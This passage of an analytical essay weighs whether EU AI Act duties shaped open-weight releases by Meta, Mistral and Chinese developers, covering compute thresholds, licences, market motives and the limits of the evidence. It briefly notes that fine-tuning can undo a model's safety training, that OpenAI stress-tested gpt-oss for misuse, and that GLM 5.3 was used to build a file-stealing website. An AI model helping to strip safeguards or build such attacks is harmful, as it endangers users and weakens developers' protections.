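Meta gave the open version extra safety training to make up for its lack of the guardrails built into Meta's own services, but users can try to undo that training. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for fine-tuning the model on the day of its release, and Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* is one of the copies Meta can't recall.

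### Is Muse Spark Open in the upper tier?

Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so it would cross the compute threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens, but Meta gives no token count in its announcement.

The closest public figure is in the training-data summary that Meta had to publish for the first Muse Spark. The company reported "more than 10 trillion" tokens for text, the same for images and video, and the same again for audio. That makes at least 30 trillion in total. If Muse Spark Open has the same size and data as the first version, its initial training took at least

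6 × (42 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 7.6 × 10^24

That figure is a minimum, and a third more tokens would put the model over the threshold. Later training and generating synthetic data could add to it. Meta used synthetic data, but disclosed only that "a collection of generative AI models" had produced it. Muse Spark Open is therefore somewhat more likely than not to be in the upper tier.

AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), an evaluation from an Irish research group, gave the summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, with no usefulness points for the section on synthetic data. Better summaries might not settle the question, because a model trained on 11 trillion text tokens and one trained on 60 trillion would both be listed as "more than 10 trillion."

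### Can Europeans use it?

Muse Spark Open accepts images, audio and video, so a company based in the EU would have had no right to build with it under the clause Meta attached to Llama 4.

Meta seems to have dropped that restriction. Riley's description of the new licence includes no geographic exclusion, and the model's hosts include Nebius, a Dutch company. But Nebius is large enough to need a separate agreement with Meta, so its access doesn't prove that a small Dutch start-up has the same rights.

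Meta launched its hosted Muse AI agent in September, but it didn't reach the UK until November, after Meta discussed data protection with the regulator, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme. The ICO didn't link the timing to those discussions, but an agent that handles people's personal data on Meta's servers raises data protection questions that a downloaded model doesn't. A company worried about those questions may find it easier to publish weights in Europe than to launch a hosted service there.

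### Whether the exemption rewards Meta's split

The Next Web's Ana Maria Constantin sees Meta's division between open and closed models as the one the exemption is built around. Constantin is right about the general design, but the reading works less well when applied to each model:

| Model | Did Meta's choice lift any duties? | What would the opposite choice have changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Probably, the documentation duties | If closed, Meta would have had to prepare both kinds of documentation |
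| Muse Spark Open | No, because of its licence | If closed, nothing below the upper tier; the duties above it would be the same but might be easier to meet |
| Muse Wonder | No | If open, nothing lifted in the upper tier |

Only Muse Glimmer fits the view that the EU duties encourage open-weight release, and Meta had other reasons to publish its weights. The model is small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*), and a company can't charge much for access to a model that customers can run themselves. Meta already prepares documentation for closed models in the EU, so open release probably saved it little work.

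When Muse Wonder launched, Constantin also wrote that Meta's duties under the Act would depend on whether it released the model's weights. That is probably wrong for a frontier model, because the Act's exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk, as Constantin had noted a month earlier.

The upper-tier duties could still have influenced Meta, since they can be harder to meet with open weights. But if they had been the main obstacle, Meta could have published Muse Wonder with a licence that excluded the EU, as it had with Llama 4. Meta may have been unwilling to do that because it would have had to keep the model out of its own European products, but withholding the weights worldwide is still a drastic way to avoid EU law.

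### Mistral published a larger model after fines began

Mistral has the strongest reason of any developer in the table to care about the AI Act, because the EU is its home market. In late October 2026, almost three months after the Commission gained its full powers, The Next Web reported that Mistral had published the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. Large 3, released in the year before the Commission could impose fines, had 675 billion.

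Mistral published a bigger open-weight model, although it should have been among the first to close its largest model if enforcement strongly deterred open release. This is limited evidence, because total parameters don't determine a model's regulatory tier and Mistral had already accepted much of the compliance work by signing the Code. Its ties to Europe also make it a poor guide to what an American company would do.

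### Chinese developers publish without signing

European companies have become significant users of Chinese open models. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% after moving to DeepSeek-V3, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Huxiu article by the legal commentator Zhang Ying (张颖). Zhang thinks the American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 made European companies more interested in models they could run on their own hardware.

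Yet the large Chinese developers have not signed the Code of Practice. They also didn't sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, though about 190 organisations did, including Meta. Commenting on the labelling code, Zhang suspects that the Chinese developers feel pressure from both sides. Committing publicly to the EU market may make the Chinese government quicker to restrict exports of advanced weights, but if they don't commit, European regulators will examine them case by case. This is an outsider's guess about their motives.

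A simpler explanation is that most of them had little to gain, because the exemption already removes the documentation duties for MIT-licensed models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. On paper, the exemption helps these companies more than Mistral, since they also don't have to appoint an EU representative.

They probably did not choose open licences for that reason. DeepSeek used the MIT licence for R1 six months before the Commission published its guidelines on which licences qualify, and Chinese developers compete with one another for users worldwide. Some may also misunderstand the rules. Zhang equates the upper tier with models of about 70 billion parameters or more, which would include nearly every Chinese model in the table, but the Act bases that tier on computation.

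Lambert's estimates suggest that the gap between American and Chinese open models narrowed in the months after enforcement began. He puts Ergo about six months behind the best closed models, whereas American open models had usually been eight or nine months behind and Chinese ones four to six. If the Commission finds it harder to fine a company with no European office, the duties should have widened the gap by discouraging Western developers more than Chinese ones.

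### Other reasons to open or close a model

Revenue explains much of Meta's behaviour, even without considering the law. Muse Wonder is available to developers through Meta's API and its coding tool, and Meta planned to use it in the paid version of the Muse agent. Publishing the weights would have let other companies sell access to the same model.

The cost of the training run is a less convincing motive. At $2 per chip-hour, 7.6 × 10^24 operations cost about $10.5 million. Meta has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure and paid $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, largely to recruit Wang, according to Constantin. A company spending that much needs income from its best models, whatever a single run costs. Staff are also scarce. Lambert quotes Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, arguing that the shortage holding back American open models is "not money,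 it's talent".

Some companies earn more when models are free. Lambert believes Nvidia supported open models so that it wouldn't depend on a few huge customers who might design their own chips. He expects some of that funding to end after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. If American open releases decline in 2027, the loss of this funding will be an alternative explanation to the EU's fines.

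Competition from China gives American companies another reason to publish model weights. In Meta's own comparison, reported by Riley, the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 all beat Muse Spark Open on a coding test but did worse at using software tools. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers wanted a good open model and worried about long-term dependence on China. Ergo meets that demand, and Amazon can also sell the computing power to run it.

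The effect of concerns about misuse is harder to separate from the effect of the law, because the upper-tier duties are meant to make developers take misuse seriously. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested the result. The Code calls for similar testing in the upper tier, but gpt-oss was below that tier. OpenAI did this work without being legally required to, so the Act can't account for all such testing.

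Developers also disagree about how much danger justifies holding a model back. Zhipu published the weights of GLM 5.3, while Anthropic has kept every comparable model closed. Lambert argued in October that GLM 5.3 had reached the hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos in April, and that little had changed in the month after GLM 5.3's weights became public. He grew less confident as reports of serious software flaws multiplied. The research group Epoch AI used GLM 5.3 to build a website that could steal files from people who visited it in Firefox.

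The American or Chinese government could change the supply of open models in Europe more abruptly than the AI Act has. Some American politicians have discussed banning open models, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, and Lambert worries about hasty state laws after the midterm elections. A company that expects a ban might release its models early or decide not to build a business on open models. Chinese limits on exporting weights could end releases that Europeans depend on.

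### Why so few cases can't isolate the law

The table has ten models from eight developers, and the decisions aren't independent. Meta and Amazon chose the same $20 million threshold, and several companies were responding to the same Chinese competitors.

Even if developers made their release decisions independently, a moderate effect would be hard to detect. Suppose developers would publish ten large open models a year without the duties, and the duties prevent two of them. Random variation alone would often take the count from ten to eight. A researcher comparing two equal periods would need about 180 releases in the first to distinguish a 20% fall from chance. This assumes that releases are random, independent events and that the fall must be twice its standard error. At ten a year, collecting 180 releases would take 18 years, so the comparison would need 18 years of data on each side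 of August 2025.

There is also no unaffected group of developers to compare with. A developer in California or Hangzhou who offers weights to Europeans has the same duties as one in Paris, so no country's releases show what would have happened without the Act. Models not offered in the EU would be the natural comparison, but there are hardly any recent ones. The Act's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other events. Within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the American government suspended access to a major model, hundreds of companies signed a letter defending open weights, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

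A change in the threshold would give researchers a better test. If the Commission raised it from 10^25 to, say, 3 × 10^25, open models between the two figures could qualify for the exemption, and nothing would change for models above or below that range. If developers then began using free licences only within that range, it would be hard to attribute the change to revenue, Chinese competition or fear of misuse. Researchers would need to know how much computation was used to train each model, and they can't work that out from Meta's published figures even for Muse Spark Open.
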